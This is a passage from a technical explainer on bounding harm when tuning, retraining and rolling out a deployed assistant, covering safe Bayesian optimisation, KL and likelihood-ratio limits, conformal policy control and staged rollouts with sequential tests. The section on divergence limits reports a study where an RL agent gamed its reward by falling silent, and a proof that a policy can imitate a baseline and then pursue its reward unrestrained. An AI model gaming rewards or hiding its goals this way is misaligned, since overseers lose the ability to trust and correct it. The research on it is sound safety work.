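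If the slope bound is correct, the certified range cannot extend past even a narrow unsafe stretch, because a reading that certifies a setting also certifies every setting in between, since those are closer to the reading. When two or more settings can be adjusted, the search can sometimes go around the unsafe region.

The operator can start a second search on the far side if there is independent evidence that a setting there is safe. Replay at 0.90 would provide some evidence, though weaker than years of service at 0.50. Some robotics methods, such as GoSafe (2021), use a backup controller that can take over during a risky trial. A chat service could imitate this with a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it and replaces it with the baseline's reply if necessary. The filter would have to catch the harms being tested for, and an operator with such a filter might deploy it regardless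 of the test.

### Many settings at once

SafeOpt works on a grid of candidate settings and checks every point when it builds its lists. With a grid spacing of 0.1, tuning one parameter needs 11 points, but tuning ten needs 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. Fiedler's team consider such methods impractical for more than about three parameters. A coarser grid can stop the search. In the running example, SafeOpt can certify settings up to 0.1125 away after the first reading, so with a spacing of 0.25 it can never certify the nearest candidate.

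Some algorithms avoid SafeOpt's grid. LoS-GP-UCB, another algorithm from Fiedler's team, treats the safe set as a collection of balls, one around each reading, and searches each ball for the most promising point. Tokmak's team use small cubes around earlier readings, each with its own fine grid. Their method improved simulated robots with six and eight settings, where SafeOpt made no noticeable progress because its grid was too coarse.

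These techniques save computing time, but the evidence still has to come from users. A ball of radius 0.1125 covers more than a fifth of the range from 0 to 1 when there is one setting, but less than a billionth of the space when there are ten. In that case, a realistic number of probes can explore only a tiny region, and the chance of finding a good setting depends on whether the model's predictions lead the search in the right direction.

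Engineers have tuned large machines by searching outward from settings known to be safe. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, 2022) reports promising experiments on two accelerators, with up to 16 settings and 224 constraints. The number of settings affects how hard the search is more than the number of constraints does, because an extra constraint adds another model to compute but no extra dimension to search.

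### Staying near the best setting so far

A simpler approach is to search only within a *trust region*, the settings within a limited distance of the best one found so far. This needs neither a slope bound nor a norm. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a trust region in Polyphony, a system that adjusts nine settings controlling how network switches and servers share capacity among three classes of traffic. Each class has a target for its slowest 1% of transfers.

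Polyphony uses a fast simulator to predict how a change will affect delays. The simulator's predictions were off by about 18% on average, and when the researchers applied its recommended settings directly, all three classes missed their targets. Polyphony therefore fits a Gaussian process to the difference between prediction and measurement, adds this correction to the simulator's predictions, and searches for the most promising change within the trust region. When it finds a better setting, it moves the region there.

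On a testbed of five machines, Polyphony met the strictest targets within 9.5 minutes, while an existing automatic tuner had not met them after an hour. Without the trust region, Polyphony made larger changes and broke targets early on, although it eventually settled. In simulations of a larger network, the full system met the targets in 19 of 24 scenarios. Zhao's team state that the system has "no formal guarantees" of finding the best settings.

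Polyphony's trust region does not guarantee that probes will avoid violations. The system penalizes leaving the region but does not forbid it. More importantly, a trust region limits how far a probe moves, but safety depends on what happens at the new setting. Suppose the assistant's operator allowed moves of 0.10 and recentred on the most useful setting each time. Three good results would take the search from 0.50 to 0.80, where the ceiling on the harmful rate is 1.7%. Polyphony reduces this danger by building the targets into its score, so a violation makes a setting look bad, but only after users have experienced it.

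Polyphony's response to sudden change would also be dangerous in other systems. If the score stays much worse than its recent best for several rounds, Polyphony treats this as a change in traffic and recentres the search region on the current settings, which lets a network adapt to a new load. If an assistant's harmful rate suddenly rose, the operator would want to return to the baseline rather than continue searching from the setting where the rise occurred.

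A trust region suits harms that are small and brief, such as slow transfers. For harmful replies, the operator could combine it with the slope-bound calculation and probe only settings that satisfy both.

### Tuning an accelerator while people are using it

SafeOpt and LoSBO never remove a setting from the safe set. That is a serious weakness in a live system, where old readings go out of date as behaviour drifts. *An optimization method to compensate accelerator performance drifts* (Zhang, Song and Huang, 2022) addresses this with Safe Robust Conjugate Direction Search, which tunes an accelerator during normal operation instead of in separate shifts.

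The method searches along one line through the settings at a time. For each candidate x′ on the line, it takes an earlier reading y at x and calculates the probability that a measurement at x′ would stay within the limit:

p = Φ((1.0 − y − L|x′ − x|) / √(2σ² + tσ_d²)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the measurement's standard error, t is the age of the reading, and σ_d is how far the system typically drifts in one unit of time. The method repeats this calculation for every earlier reading and keeps the highest probability. It then probes the farthest candidate that is safe enough, for example one with p above 99%. Once the readings enclose the best point, the method fits a parabola to locate that point.

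In the running example, a fresh reading of 0.50% at the baseline allows a move to about 0.60. If the harmful rate drifts by about 0.02 points a day in random directions, the same reading allows a move only to about 0.56 after 30 days. An operator who wants to go further has to measure the baseline again.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real storage ring, a machine that keeps a beam circulating. They varied one magnet to imitate drift while the algorithm adjusted two others, and report that the algorithm could keep the measured disturbance to the beam below the threshold during tuning. To set the slope bound, they scanned the settings across their full range beforehand and used the steepest slope they found. An accelerator can be scanned this way in a dedicated test session, but scanning the assistant would mean serving every setting from 0 to 1 to users, unless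 replay could replace the scan.

If the algorithm finds no sufficiently safe candidate outside the range it has already covered, it lowers the required probability of safety in steps until it finds one or reaches a preset floor. An operator with a fixed risk tolerance should set that floor equal to the starting requirement, so that the search stops instead of lowering the requirement.

Taking the highest probability over all readings biases the algorithm further towards optimism. Ten readings at the same setting will usually include one that is too low by chance, and the algorithm will rely on that one. Averaging repeated readings first would remove most of this bias.

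Zhang's team expect occasional probes to exceed the threshold even when the algorithm tracks the drift successfully, and they advise against using it for high-risk applications.

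## Limiting how far a whole policy may change

The search methods described so far adjust one or a few settings. Retraining a model changes millions or billions of internal numbers at once, and the size of those changes poorly predicts how much the model's behavior will change. An operator who wants to limit the change in behavior can instead compare the old and new models' policies, meaning the probabilities each model assigns to the possible replies to the same request.

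Suppose the operator retrains the assistant on doubtful requests and, to keep the arithmetic short, the assistant has only three possible replies.

| Reply | Baseline policy | New policy | New ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| General advice | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Full instructions | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

Only full instructions cause harm, and they do so 20% of the time. The harmful rate on doubtful requests is therefore 1% under the baseline and 10% under the new policy. If half of all requests are doubtful and the other half never lead to harm, the baseline's overall harmful rate is 0.5%, as before, and the overall limit of 1.0% corresponds to a limit of 2% on doubtful requests.

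### Likelihood ratios and KL divergence

The last column of the table lists *likelihood ratios*. For a reply a to a request x, the ratio is π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), where π is the new policy and π₀ the baseline. It is how many times as often the new policy gives that reply as the baseline does.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, combines these ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the ratio, weighted by how often the new policy gives each reply:

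KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

In the example this is 0.20 × ln 0.29 + 0.30 × ln 1.2 + 0.50 × ln 10, or about 0.96 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. This is the average evidence that one reply from the new policy gives an observer that it came from the new policy rather than the baseline. Swapping the two policies gives 0.72, so the order matters.

Developers often limit KL divergence when they train language models, and trust-region methods in reinforcement learning cap how much the policy changes at each update. It is stricter to cap the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's for every output. If no ratio exceeds β, the KL divergence is at most ln β, but some outputs can have a very large ratio even when the KL divergence is small.

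### Why a small average can hide a rare harm

Suppose the baseline gives a certain catastrophic reply once in a million times, the new policy gives it once in a thousand, and the relative frequencies of all other replies stay the same. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln 1,000 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

If a service sends a million replies a day and a new policy raises the number of catastrophic ones from one a day to a thousand, the KL divergence from the old policy can be as low as 0.006 nats. The divergence is small because it averages the log of the probability ratio between the two policies over the new policy's replies, and only one in a thousand of those is catastrophic. Capping the ratio at 2 for every reply would allow at most two catastrophic replies a day on average.

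KL divergence is more informative about common harms. Raising the assistant's overall harmful rate from 0.5% to 1.0% takes a divergence of at least 0.0019 nats, because grouping replies into harmful and harmless can only lower the divergence. Any policy closer to the baseline than that stays within the 1.0% limit. But this bound is very tight, about a 500th of the divergence between the two policies in the table.

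### How small updates add up

An operator who retrains the assistant every week might allow each version a KL divergence of at most 0.002 nats from the last. The operator can bound the overall change by adding up the *total variation distances* between successive versions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of replies. KL divergences can't be added in this way. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(KL/2), which here is √0.001, or about 0.032 per update. After 50 updates, the bound on the overall change is 1.58. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the bound rules nothing out from the 32nd update onward, when it first exceeds 1.

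The real change may be much smaller if the updates push in different directions. Suppose the policy chooses the length of a reply from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. An update of 0.002 nats can shift the average length by about 6.3 words. If all 50 updates lengthen replies, the average grows by 316 words and the final policy is 5 nats from the original. If each update is as likely to shorten replies as to lengthen them, the average typically ends about 45 words from where it began, and the final policy is about 0.1 nats from the original.

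Harm can accumulate quickly over successive updates. An update of 0.002 nats could raise the harmful rate from 0.5% to 1.0%, and a second of the same size could raise it to 1.7%. As with relative limits, the operator should therefore compare each new version with the original baseline, which also shows whether successive updates are adding up or cancelling out.

### Whether an unsafe policy can lie close to a safe one

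A limit on distance may protect well against random changes but poorly against training, which pushes a policy towards whatever raises its score. If an unsafe policy with a high score lies within the limit, training may find it. The calculation with the catastrophic reply shows that such policies can exist in theory.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model, played the student, and the agent earned a reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. An untouched copy of Mixtral served as the baseline. The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each unit of divergence from the baseline, but could not find a setting that worked. A low penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a high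 penalty kept it from learning at all. They instead built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) could not exceed a fixed budget.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the rating model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Almost all of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence. Staying silent added little more, because a model that has just seen several empty messages gives a high probability to another. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the baseline teacher to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%.

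Training therefore found a bad policy within the budget, but the budget was generous. Ten nats is enough to make a behaviour with a baseline probability of one in 22,000 almost certain, and the resulting harm was that the teacher was unhelpful. The experiment is weak evidence about what happens when an operator allows only 0.002 nats per reply.

More usefully, Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should count total divergence rather than divergence per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. Limits on per-token probability ratios have the same problem. If each token is at most 1.05 times as likely under the new policy, a particular message of 256 tokens can still be about 270,000 times as likely.

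They also prove a more general result about baselines that imitate a trusted source, as a language model imitates human writing. A careful imitator cannot rule out unusual behaviour in situations it has never seen. A policy can therefore copy the imitator until something unprecedented happens, and then pursue its reward without restraint. The KL divergence needed for this depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, and does not grow directly with the amount of training data. The proof concerns an idealized predictor that no real computer can run, and they say that current systems are too weak to show the full effect.

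Their simplest point, which does not need this idealization, is that staying close to an imitation does not guarantee staying close to the original. Suppose a trusted person never gives a particular dangerous answer, and a model imitating that person gives it once in a thousand times. The person's policy diverges from the model's by only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the model's has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person's policy, because it sometimes gives the answer the person never would.

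Cohen and colleagues suggest a different baseline, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. The baseline asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. The researchers prove that staying close to this baseline is at least as strict as staying close to the person. They could not test it, because nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently.

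Bounded probing avoids part of this problem because its baseline is the system already in service, and the operator has measured how often that system causes harm. Probing can still amplify rare behaviour. A ratio cap deals with this when the harm occurs within a single reply, but when harm builds up over a conversation, the cap has to cover the whole conversation.

### Replacing the baseline only when stored replies support it

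Another approach is to check whether the new policy will do at least as well as the old one, however much the two differ. It comes from research on *bandits*, problems in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the result of that choice. In a contextual bandit, the program also sees some information before choosing, such as a user's request.

*Conservative* bandit methods assume that a learning program can always take the baseline's actions without risk. They count the program as safe if, at every point in time, its average reward so far is at least as high as the baseline's would have been. One such method, Conservative Linear Contextual Bandits, maintains a range of plausible values for the parameters that determine rewards and solves an optimization problem before each choice. It works only if rewards depend linearly on the available information, and Jagerman,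 Markov and de Rijke found it too slow for their datasets in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020).

Their alternative, the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), keeps the baseline in service while it trains a new policy on the baseline's stored results. To estimate how the new policy would perform, it reweights those results. If the baseline chose action aᵢ with probability pᵢ and earned reward rᵢ, the estimate after t actions is

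(1/t) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ.

The operator can estimate harm in the same way. Suppose 1,000 stored replies to doubtful requests include 50 sets of full instructions, of which 10 were harmful. The new policy gives full instructions ten times as often, so each harmful reply counts ten times. The estimated rate of harmful replies is therefore 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The operator can make this estimate without serving the new policy to anyone.

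The weights also magnify chance errors. A count of 10 harmful replies typically varies by about 3, so the estimate is 10% give or take 3 points. SEA therefore calculates a margin of error and replaces the policy in service only when the lowest plausible reward of the new policy is at least the highest plausible reward of the old one. The margin can be very wide. One term in it is

7b ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

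where b is the largest possible weighted reward and δ is the chance that the margin is too narrow. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the baseline takes some actions only once in a thousand times, b can be 1,000. With δ at 5%, this term alone is still 0.86 after 10,000 actions.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, the chance of deploying a worse policy is at most 2δ, which is 10% for the δ used in their experiments. SEA makes a decision after every action, so the chance of this happening at least once in a run could be higher.

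In simulations of text classification and search ranking, with three datasets each, SEA never replaced a policy with a worse one. On one classification dataset with accurate feedback, it earned about 338,000 more points than the baseline over a million rounds. When clicks were nearly random, SEA was too cautious to replace the baseline on two of the three ranking datasets, although ordinary learning methods improved on it. On the third, an ordinary method fell below the baseline early on, and SEA correctly held back from replacing it.

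The researchers also tested a version without margins of error, which deploys a new policy as soon as its estimated average is higher. This version was safe in every experiment and often earned more than SEA. The simulations therefore do not show that the margins were necessary, although a harm that occurs one time in a million would be unlikely to appear in them.

### Choosing how much of a new policy to use

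SEA either deploys the new policy or doesn't. The operator in the example would have to reject it, because 10% is far above the 2% tolerance. *Conformal Policy Control* offers a way to use part of the new policy and to determine how much from the stored replies.

The method starts by clipping the new policy. For a chosen β, it caps each probability at β times the baseline's and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

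new probability ∝ min(π(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).

With β at 2, the caps for the three replies are 1.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Only the last cap has an effect, cutting the probability of full instructions from 0.50 to 0.10. The three probabilities then add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

| β | Refusal | General advice | Full instructions | Harmful rate | Final ratio for full instructions |
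|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 10.0% | 10.0 |

Rescaling can push the final ratio above β. At β = 1, the clipped policy gives full instructions twice as often as the baseline. An operator who promises that no reply will become more than twice as likely should check the final ratios, since setting β = 2 would break that promise.

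At β = 1, the assistant also gives general advice half the time, more than under either original policy. On doubtful requests, the clipped policy's KL divergence from the baseline is 0.19 nats. A KL budget that guaranteed a harmful rate of at most 2% would allow only 0.004 nats, so it would forbid this policy even though the policy meets the tolerance. The budget is this strict because it must hold even if the whole change goes toward harmful replies, whereas reweighted replies show where the harm actually is.

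The operator can produce the clipped policy without retraining. The new model drafts a reply, and the software keeps it with probability β divided by the draft's likelihood ratio, or always if the result exceeds 1. If the software rejects the draft, the model writes another. At β = 1, the software keeps every refusal, 83% of drafts with general advice and 10% of those with full instructions. It keeps half of all drafts, so each reply takes two drafts on average.

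Drafting from the new model takes a lot of computation for long texts. If a long reply is 22,000 times as likely under the new model as under the baseline, the software will keep it only once in 22,000 times at β = 1. Drafting from the baseline takes less computation when β is small. But many small differences between the models can still add up to extreme likelihood ratios for long replies, and a low cap then leaves little of the new model's behaviour.

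### Choosing β from the baseline's own replies

Estimating the harmful rate for every β and taking the largest β whose estimate is within the tolerance tends to select an estimate that is too low by chance. *Conformal Policy Control* adapts conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a setting so that the average loss on the next case stays below a declared level. The original method requires the loss to fall steadily as the setting becomes more cautious, but a policy's harmful rate might rise and then fall as β increases. The new method therefore starts at the smallest β, which reproduces the baseline, increases β until a value fails, and uses the last value that passed. Like SafeOpt, it cannot reach a good policy beyond an unsafe range.

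At each β, the method reweights the stored replies to match the clipped policy. It then adds one imaginary reply, which stands for the next reply the system will give. Nobody has seen that reply, so the method assumes the worst possible loss B and gives it the largest weight any reply could have. The β passes if

(Σ wᵢ lᵢ + w_max B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α,

where lᵢ is the loss on stored reply i, wᵢ is its weight, w_max is the weight of the imaginary reply and α is the risk tolerance.

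In the example, a harmful reply has a loss of 1 and any other reply has a loss of 0, so B is 1. The log of 1,000 replies contains 10 harmful ones. At β = 1, each harmful reply has a weight of 2, the weights add up to 1,000 and w_max is 2. The left side is (20 + 2)/1,002, or 2.2%, which exceeds the 2% tolerance even though the true rate is exactly 2%. The largest β that passes is about 0.80. The table shows how this depends on the number of stored replies, assuming exactly 1% of the replies in each log are harmful.

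| Stored replies | Harmful replies among them | Largest β that passes | True harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.80 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 2.0% |

With 100 replies, the imaginary one counts for so much that the assistant stays almost exactly at the baseline.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the baseline's true risk is within the tolerance, that losses lie between 0 and B, and that every reply possible under one policy is possible under the others. It also requires that some β passes. The expected loss on the next reply is then at most

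α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures instability as the average proportional change in the chosen β when one stored reply replaces another. If α is 2%, B is 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 2.98%. The guarantee is therefore somewhat weaker than the operator's declared tolerance, and the gap is larger for small logs. With 9 harmful replies in 1,000 instead of 10, the largest β that passes would rise from 0.80 to about 1.0.

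Unlike the searches with a slope bound, this method does not require the operator to guess how fast harm rises. The proof requires only that the policy changes smoothly with β, and clipping ensures this. Doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any reply.

The operator needs to know the probability of each stored reply under both policies. A company that runs its own models can calculate this, but a customer renting a model may not be able to. When the log comes from several rounds of deployment, the exact weights in the theorem are too slow to compute. The researchers instead treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover the version they ran.

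The guarantee is an average over requests, so the rate of harm can be much higher for some users. It is also an average over the logs the operator might have collected, so an unlucky log can lead to a β that is too high. *Conformal Policy Control* contrasts this with Seldonian algorithms, which accept a policy only if it satisfies its constraint with a declared probability. These algorithms protect better against an unlucky log, but they cannot make an existing unsafe policy safe enough to use.

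The mix of user requests must also stay the same. The weights correct for the change in policy but not for changes in what users ask, so if requests drift, the operator has to collect new replies and choose β again.

Changes can again accumulate over repeated rounds, because the method allows each round's clipped policy to serve as the reference for the next. If each round lets a reply become twice as likely, ten rounds can make it 1,024 times as likely. The check on harm runs every round, but a harm too rare to appear in the log would affect the check only through the imaginary reply. Capping the final ratio against the original baseline would limit the total change.

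### How well it worked in experiments

The researchers tested policy control on three kinds of task. In the first, a program chose which data points to label to improve a prediction model, on datasets about a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. Some points broke an artificial rule, and the tolerance for violations was 20%. The method kept violations at that level on all three datasets, and prediction errors still fell. In some cases errors fell further than without control, probably because the program wasted fewer choices on unusable points.

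In a harder test that imitated protein design, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of them invalid under the test's rules. Without control, the share of invalid proposals soon exceeded 80%. The method controlled that share, and with tolerances above 60% its search slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one.

They also compared the method with a standard constrained search on a problem with two adjustable numbers and a tolerance of 40%. At all three levels of randomness they tried, the controlled version stayed well below 40%, while the standard search exceeded it. The controlled version's results were about as good or better.

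These results show that the method can enforce a declared rate without trial and error, and that this need not slow learning. However, the tolerances ranged from 20% to more than 60%, and a violation, such as an invalid sequence, wasted an attempt but hurt nobody. An operator with a tolerance of 2% needs far more stored replies for the same precision, and none of these tests involved a live system with users.

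A fourth experiment used a related method to filter false claims from a language model's medical answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the share of false claims at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The experiment adjusted a filter and left the model's policy unchanged, so it is better evidence for the underlying statistics than for the control of policies.

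### Adding actions the baseline never takes

Reweighting cannot provide evidence about an action that never appears in the log. Clipping gives such an action a probability of zero, which is safe but prevents the operator from learning about it. Music and film services face this problem whenever they add new titles.

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, first built a method that trains a policy on stored data and requires a cautious estimate of the policy's value to be at least 95% of the baseline's value. They trained on half the data and checked this requirement on the other half, because the margin of error is valid only when the policy is independent of the data used to test it. SEA trains and tests on the same log, which leaves a gap in its guarantee.

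In simulations based on film ratings, with 800 existing films and 200 new ones, the method never fell below the floor. It also hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the baseline was much worse than choosing at random.

Their DEPSUE framework then spreads the learning over several deployments and lets later policies fall below the floor by as much as earlier ones exceeded it. Suppose the floor on the assistant's usefulness score is 0.57 and the first deployment averages 0.62. The second then needs a cautious estimate of only 2 × 0.57 − 0.62 = 0.52 to keep the average over both at or above the floor. This limits the running total, so it has the usual drawback that the gains and losses may fall on different users.

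The researchers tested DEPSUE on a dataset of labelled documents converted into simulated choices and rewards. They compared it with a simple rule that follows the baseline 95% of the time and picks a new action at random the other 5%. The table gives the results of 30 runs for a poor baseline and a nearly optimal one.

| Baseline | Method | Share of new actions | Value relative to baseline | Runs below the floor |
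|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Fixed 5% | 5.0% | 0.992 | 0 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, one deployment | 9.1% | 1.094 | 0 |
| Poor | DEPSUE, five deployments | 10.8% | 1.032 | 0 |
| Nearly optimal | Fixed 5% | 5.0% | 0.978 | 0 |
| Nearly optimal | DEPSUE, one deployment | 1.1% | 1.038 | 0 |
| Nearly optimal | DEPSUE, five deployments | 2.4% | 0.968 | 2 |

With a poor baseline, DEPSUE tried more new actions than the fixed rule and achieved a higher value. With a nearly optimal baseline, five deployments were worse than the fixed rule on every measure in the table. Kiyohara and colleagues write that DEPSUE satisfied the constraint "perfectly", but two runs fell below the floor. A live system usually stays in service because it works well, so its operator is more likely to have a nearly optimal baseline than a poor one.

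Their floor also applies to value, and a surplus of useful answers doesn't show how harmful a new kind of reply might be. The assistant's operator can adapt the fixed rule by assuming that every reply of the new kind is harmful. Giving such replies in 0.5% of cases, or 100 of the test group's 20,000 daily replies, would then raise the group's harmful rate from 0.5% to just under 1.0%. The harm budget of 1,000 would run out in ten days, though graders would notice the problem on the first day. If instead 3,000 such replies produced no harm, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that the new kind is harmful less than 0.1% of the time, and could then use it more often.

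## Widening a change from a few users to all

A change that has stayed within its limits on 2% of traffic does little good until more users receive it. Raising exposure is itself a step, because it multiplies the total harm. Suppose a new setting raises the assistant's harmful rate by 0.5 percentage points, from 0.5% to the limit of 1.0%. With a million replies a day, that adds 50 harmful replies a day at 1% exposure and 5,000 at full exposure.

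### Canary releases, A/B tests and staged rollouts

In a *canary release*, the operator sends a small share of traffic to a new version and compares it with the old version running at the same time, to check whether anything has broken. In an *A/B test*, the operator splits users at random between two versions to measure how much better the new one is, which takes more users than a canary release. In a *staged rollout*, the operator gives the new version to more users in steps until everyone has it, and can stop or roll back at any step.

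Two kinds of fault explain why operators use several stages. The table shows what happens with the 0.5-point rise if the operator compares the new version with an equally large group on the baseline, grades one reply per conversation, and needs six hours to roll back after detecting the problem. A standard test needs about 4,700 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting this rise.

| Exposure | Extra harmful replies per day | Time to grade 4,700 conversations | Extra harmful replies before rollback |
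|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 2.3 days | 130 |
| 5% | 250 | 11 hours | 180 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 3 hours | 370 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 1 hour | 740 |

About 120 of the extra harmful replies in every row occur before detection, because the test needs the same number of conversations at any exposure. Only the harm during the six-hour delay grows with exposure. For a mild fault, staying at 1% therefore prevents little harm and takes days longer.

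Nearly all the harm from a severe fault occurs during the delay. If the new version made 10% of replies harmful, the operator would detect it after about 80 conversations. During the six-hour delay that followed, users would receive about 240 extra harmful replies at 1% exposure and about 11,900 at 50%. The first stage should therefore be small to limit the harm from severe faults, and a later stage should be large so that the operator can measure mild ones.

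Xu and colleagues built LinkedIn's SQR framework (for speed, quality and risk) around this distinction. LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year, and its staff typically spent about six days at every stage, whether exposure was 5% or 50%. SQR divides a rollout into four phases:

1. Small stages limit the damage from a bad change. The operator should leave them as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
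2. A stage at 50% measures the effect. The variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the exposure, so it is about 25 times lower at 50% than at 1%. This stage lasts at least a week, to cover weekday and weekend users.
3. Optional stages above 50%, each lasting a day or less, check that the servers can carry the load.
4. An optional *holdout* keeps a small group, such as 5% of users, on the old version for a month or more, to show whether the effect lasts.

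At LinkedIn, testing a change on 10% of users for one week gives a more precise result than testing it on 5% for two weeks, for almost all of the company's measures. This is probably because many of the second week's visitors are already in the test. Most staff the company polled had expected the longer test to give the clearer result. Small stages can also lose more revenue in total. A change that cuts revenue by 1% loses 1.4% of a day's revenue in two weeks at 10%, without anyone detecting it. At 50%, two days are enough to detect it, and the loss is 1.0%.

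Changing the share of users who have the new version during a test can distort its comparison with the old one, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that 0.4% of replies are harmful on Friday and 0.8% on Saturday, whichever version users have. The operator gives the new version to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday, while everyone else keeps the old one. Over both days, the new version's harmful rate is 0.79% and the old version's is 0.53%, because almost all of the new version's traffic came on Saturday.

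*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber compares groups of users during a staged rollout. Uber keeps the comparison group the same size as the group with the new version and leaves all other users out of the analysis. In the paper's example, both groups grow from 1% to 5%, 20% and 50% of users over four days, and everyone gets the new version on the fifth day.

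### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An operator watching for harm will want to check the results every day, or every minute, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for one look at a fixed amount of data. As results accumulate, the measured difference between two identical groups drifts up and down by chance, so each check is another opportunity to flag a harmless change by mistake. If the false alarm rate is 5% for a single check, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% with 10 evenly spaced checks and about 25% with 20.

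Constant checking makes false alarms much more common. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, generated 100 pairs of data streams, with both streams in each pair following the same distribution. They applied two common tests after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 readings per stream. One test raised false alarms in 64 of the 100 cases and the other in 57. Developers at Netflix, where the researchers worked, had been repeating such tests during releases to catch problems early. False alarms send developers looking for faults that don't exist, and people eventually stop trusting the test.

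Repeated checks can also make a harmful change look safe. If the operator checks the risk every day and widens exposure the first time it appears low enough, a risky change has several chances to pass by mistake. For a safety limit, passing a harmful change is a worse error than a false alarm.

### Tests that allow checking at any time

A *sequential test* keeps its false alarm rate below a chosen level however often the operator looks. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, provide one that suits harmful replies because it needs only counts. The operator runs two groups of equal size and notes which group each harmful reply comes from. If the new version is no more harmful than the old one, each harmful reply is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. The test weighs this possibility against a biased coin, treating every degree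 of bias as equally likely beforehand. After a harmful replies from the new version and b from the old, the odds in favour of a bias are

2^(a+b) × a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

The odds begin at 1. After two harmful replies, they are 4/3 if both came from the same group and 2/3 if one came from each. With a fair coin these two cases are equally likely, so the average is 1, and it stays at 1 however many replies follow. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An operator who raises the alarm when the odds reach 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

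If the new version doubles the harmful rate from 0.5% to 1.0%, about 6,000 conversations in each group should produce 60 harmful replies from the new version and 30 from the old, which gives odds of 20.2. That many conversations takes about three days at 1% exposure. A test with one planned look would flag a difference of two standard errors, and 60 against 30 is more than three. An operator who wants to be free to look at any time needs stronger evidence at each look.

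A sequential test needs fewer extra conversations than it seems, because it can stop early when the evidence is clear. For the same rise, approximations in the paper by Zhao and colleagues give an average of about 4,600 conversations in each group, close to the 4,700 for a single look. But the operator has to be ready to collect about 7,500 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Lindon and Malek's test also works when traffic changes. When harmful replies rise at night, they rise in both groups, so each group's share of them stays the same. The operator can use the same formula to check the experiment for faults by counting users instead of harmful replies. If a planned equal split has put 5,200 users in one group and 4,800 in the other, the odds of a fault are about 37 to 1. The software may be losing records from one group. If the lost conversations are the ones that went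 wrong, that group's harmful rate will look too low.

For estimates, the equivalent tool is a *confidence sequence*. This is a range that the operator can recalculate after every reply, with a 95% chance that all of the ranges contain the true value. The version Uber uses is

d ± √[V(V + τ)/τ × (2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + τ)/V))],

where d is the measured difference, V is its variance, α is the false alarm rate and τ is a constant that reflects how large a difference the operator expects. At its narrowest, this range extends about three standard errors to either side, compared with two for an ordinary 95% range. The operator therefore needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision.

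Sequential tests still assume independent observations. When Zhao and colleagues ran hourly tests for a week on real Uber data, treating repeated actions by the same user as independent pushed the false alarm rate above the intended 5%. They corrected this by dividing users at random into ten blocks, recalculating the result with each block left out in turn, and using the variation in those results to estimate the noise. The assistant's operator needs a similar correction, because one person may have many conversations in the same test.

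### Netflix's canary method

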